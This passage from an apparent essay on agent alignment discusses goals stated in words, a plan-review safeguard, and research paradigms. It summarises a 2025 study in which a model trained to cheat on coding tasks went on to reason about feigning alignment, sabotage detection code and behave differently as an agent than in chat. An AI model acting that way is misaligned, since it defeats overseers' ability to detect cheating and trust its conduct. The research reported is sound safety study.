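Because WorldMind's rules and goal are both text, a person could edit either without changing the other. This is close to the separation of knowledge and goals that many proposals for planners depend on, but it covers only what is written down. Most of the agent's knowledge and all of its trained habits remain in the language model's weights.

### Giving an agent its goal in words

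Herd's proposal for language-model agents relies on this kind of separation. Whenever the agent plans, the harness would include the goal in the prompt in ordinary words, and the model would interpret it using what it has learned about language. In *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023), Herd added a safeguard in which a separate call to a language model reviews a plan before the agent carries it out.

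A goal written in words is easy to inspect and can be changed in seconds, without finding the pattern of neurons that represents it. But the instruction is only an input to the policy, and training determines how the policy responds to it. If training rewarded a model for passing tests by any means, an instruction to solve problems honestly may have little effect. A model that reviews the agent may have the same fault, especially if it is a copy of the agent.

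In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that the effects of such rewards can spread well beyond the original task. They gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early with a code that signals success. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because a model could cheat on them.

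As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests it had never trained on. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own study, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage the work in ways that would make cheating harder to detect. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

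Stating in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable there worked better. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. The tasks rewarded the same tricks in both cases, so what the model learned from the reward depended partly on how the prompt described the cheating. This fits Turner's argument that reward strengthens the thoughts that lead up to it. The researchers deliberately made cheating likely, so their numbers don't indicate how often ordinary training has such effects.

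The lessons about reward apply well to language models. Like planners, language models can game a specification or learn a goal that merely coincided with reward, and the main MONA experiments used language models. Byrnes's argument about concealment also applies in principle, since most rewards for language models depend only on behaviour. The optimizer's curse also occurs when a harness generates many drafts and keeps the one that a learned reward model rates highest. Editing a value function mostly doesn't apply. The closest equivalents are changing the prompt or the model's activations, and neither changes what the model has learned.

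### What advanced agents will be

How much the work on planners matters depends partly on whether language models remain the leading design. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) expected them to stop improving before they could transform the world, and thought a more brain-like algorithm would probably transform it instead. In December 2025, in *My AGI safety research*, he still guessed that language models would level off before AGI, but conceded that they hadn't yet. In late 2026, language-model agents are still advancing fast, and the publication Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling them up would stop working any time soon.

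In June 2026 Byrnes wrote that he basically stood by his view but regretted the word "plateau". He compared language models to chess engines, which keep getting better at chess but will never take over the world. He now says that language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that are essential for transforming the world.

This version is harder to test, because progress on benchmarks can't count against it unless Byrnes specifies what language models will never do. He keeps his reasons mostly private in case they help someone build dangerous AI sooner. The plateau he originally predicted has not arrived. He argues that a plateau would be no reason to relax, because better algorithms might need no more computing power than GPT-4 did, or much less.

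Alternatives to language models may still partly resemble them. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree and argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. If AGI shares only these features with today's models, research on reward and generalization should still apply to it, but research on prompts and written reasoning might not. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, estimates a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

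Yann LeCun left Meta to build world models at his startup AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end. AMI's planned models would predict the results of actions in an abstract form that leaves out unnecessary detail. At Google DeepMind, a model called Genie 3 turns written descriptions into interactive worlds for AI agents, but the agents can use them for only a few minutes and can't do much beyond walking and jumping.

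David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, without imitating human data. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation and has since hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, has also invested and is helping the company get visas and access to supercomputers. The fund's announcement doesn't discuss how to make such agents safe. Silver proposes letting users correct the reward, and LeCun proposes building in guardrails.

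Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous". He thinks language models are probably easier to align because they pick up roughly normal human values from their training text. An agent that learned only from its own experience wouldn't get those values from pretraining. It would also start out unable to understand a goal stated in words, so at first its developers would have to shape its goals another way, such as through reward.
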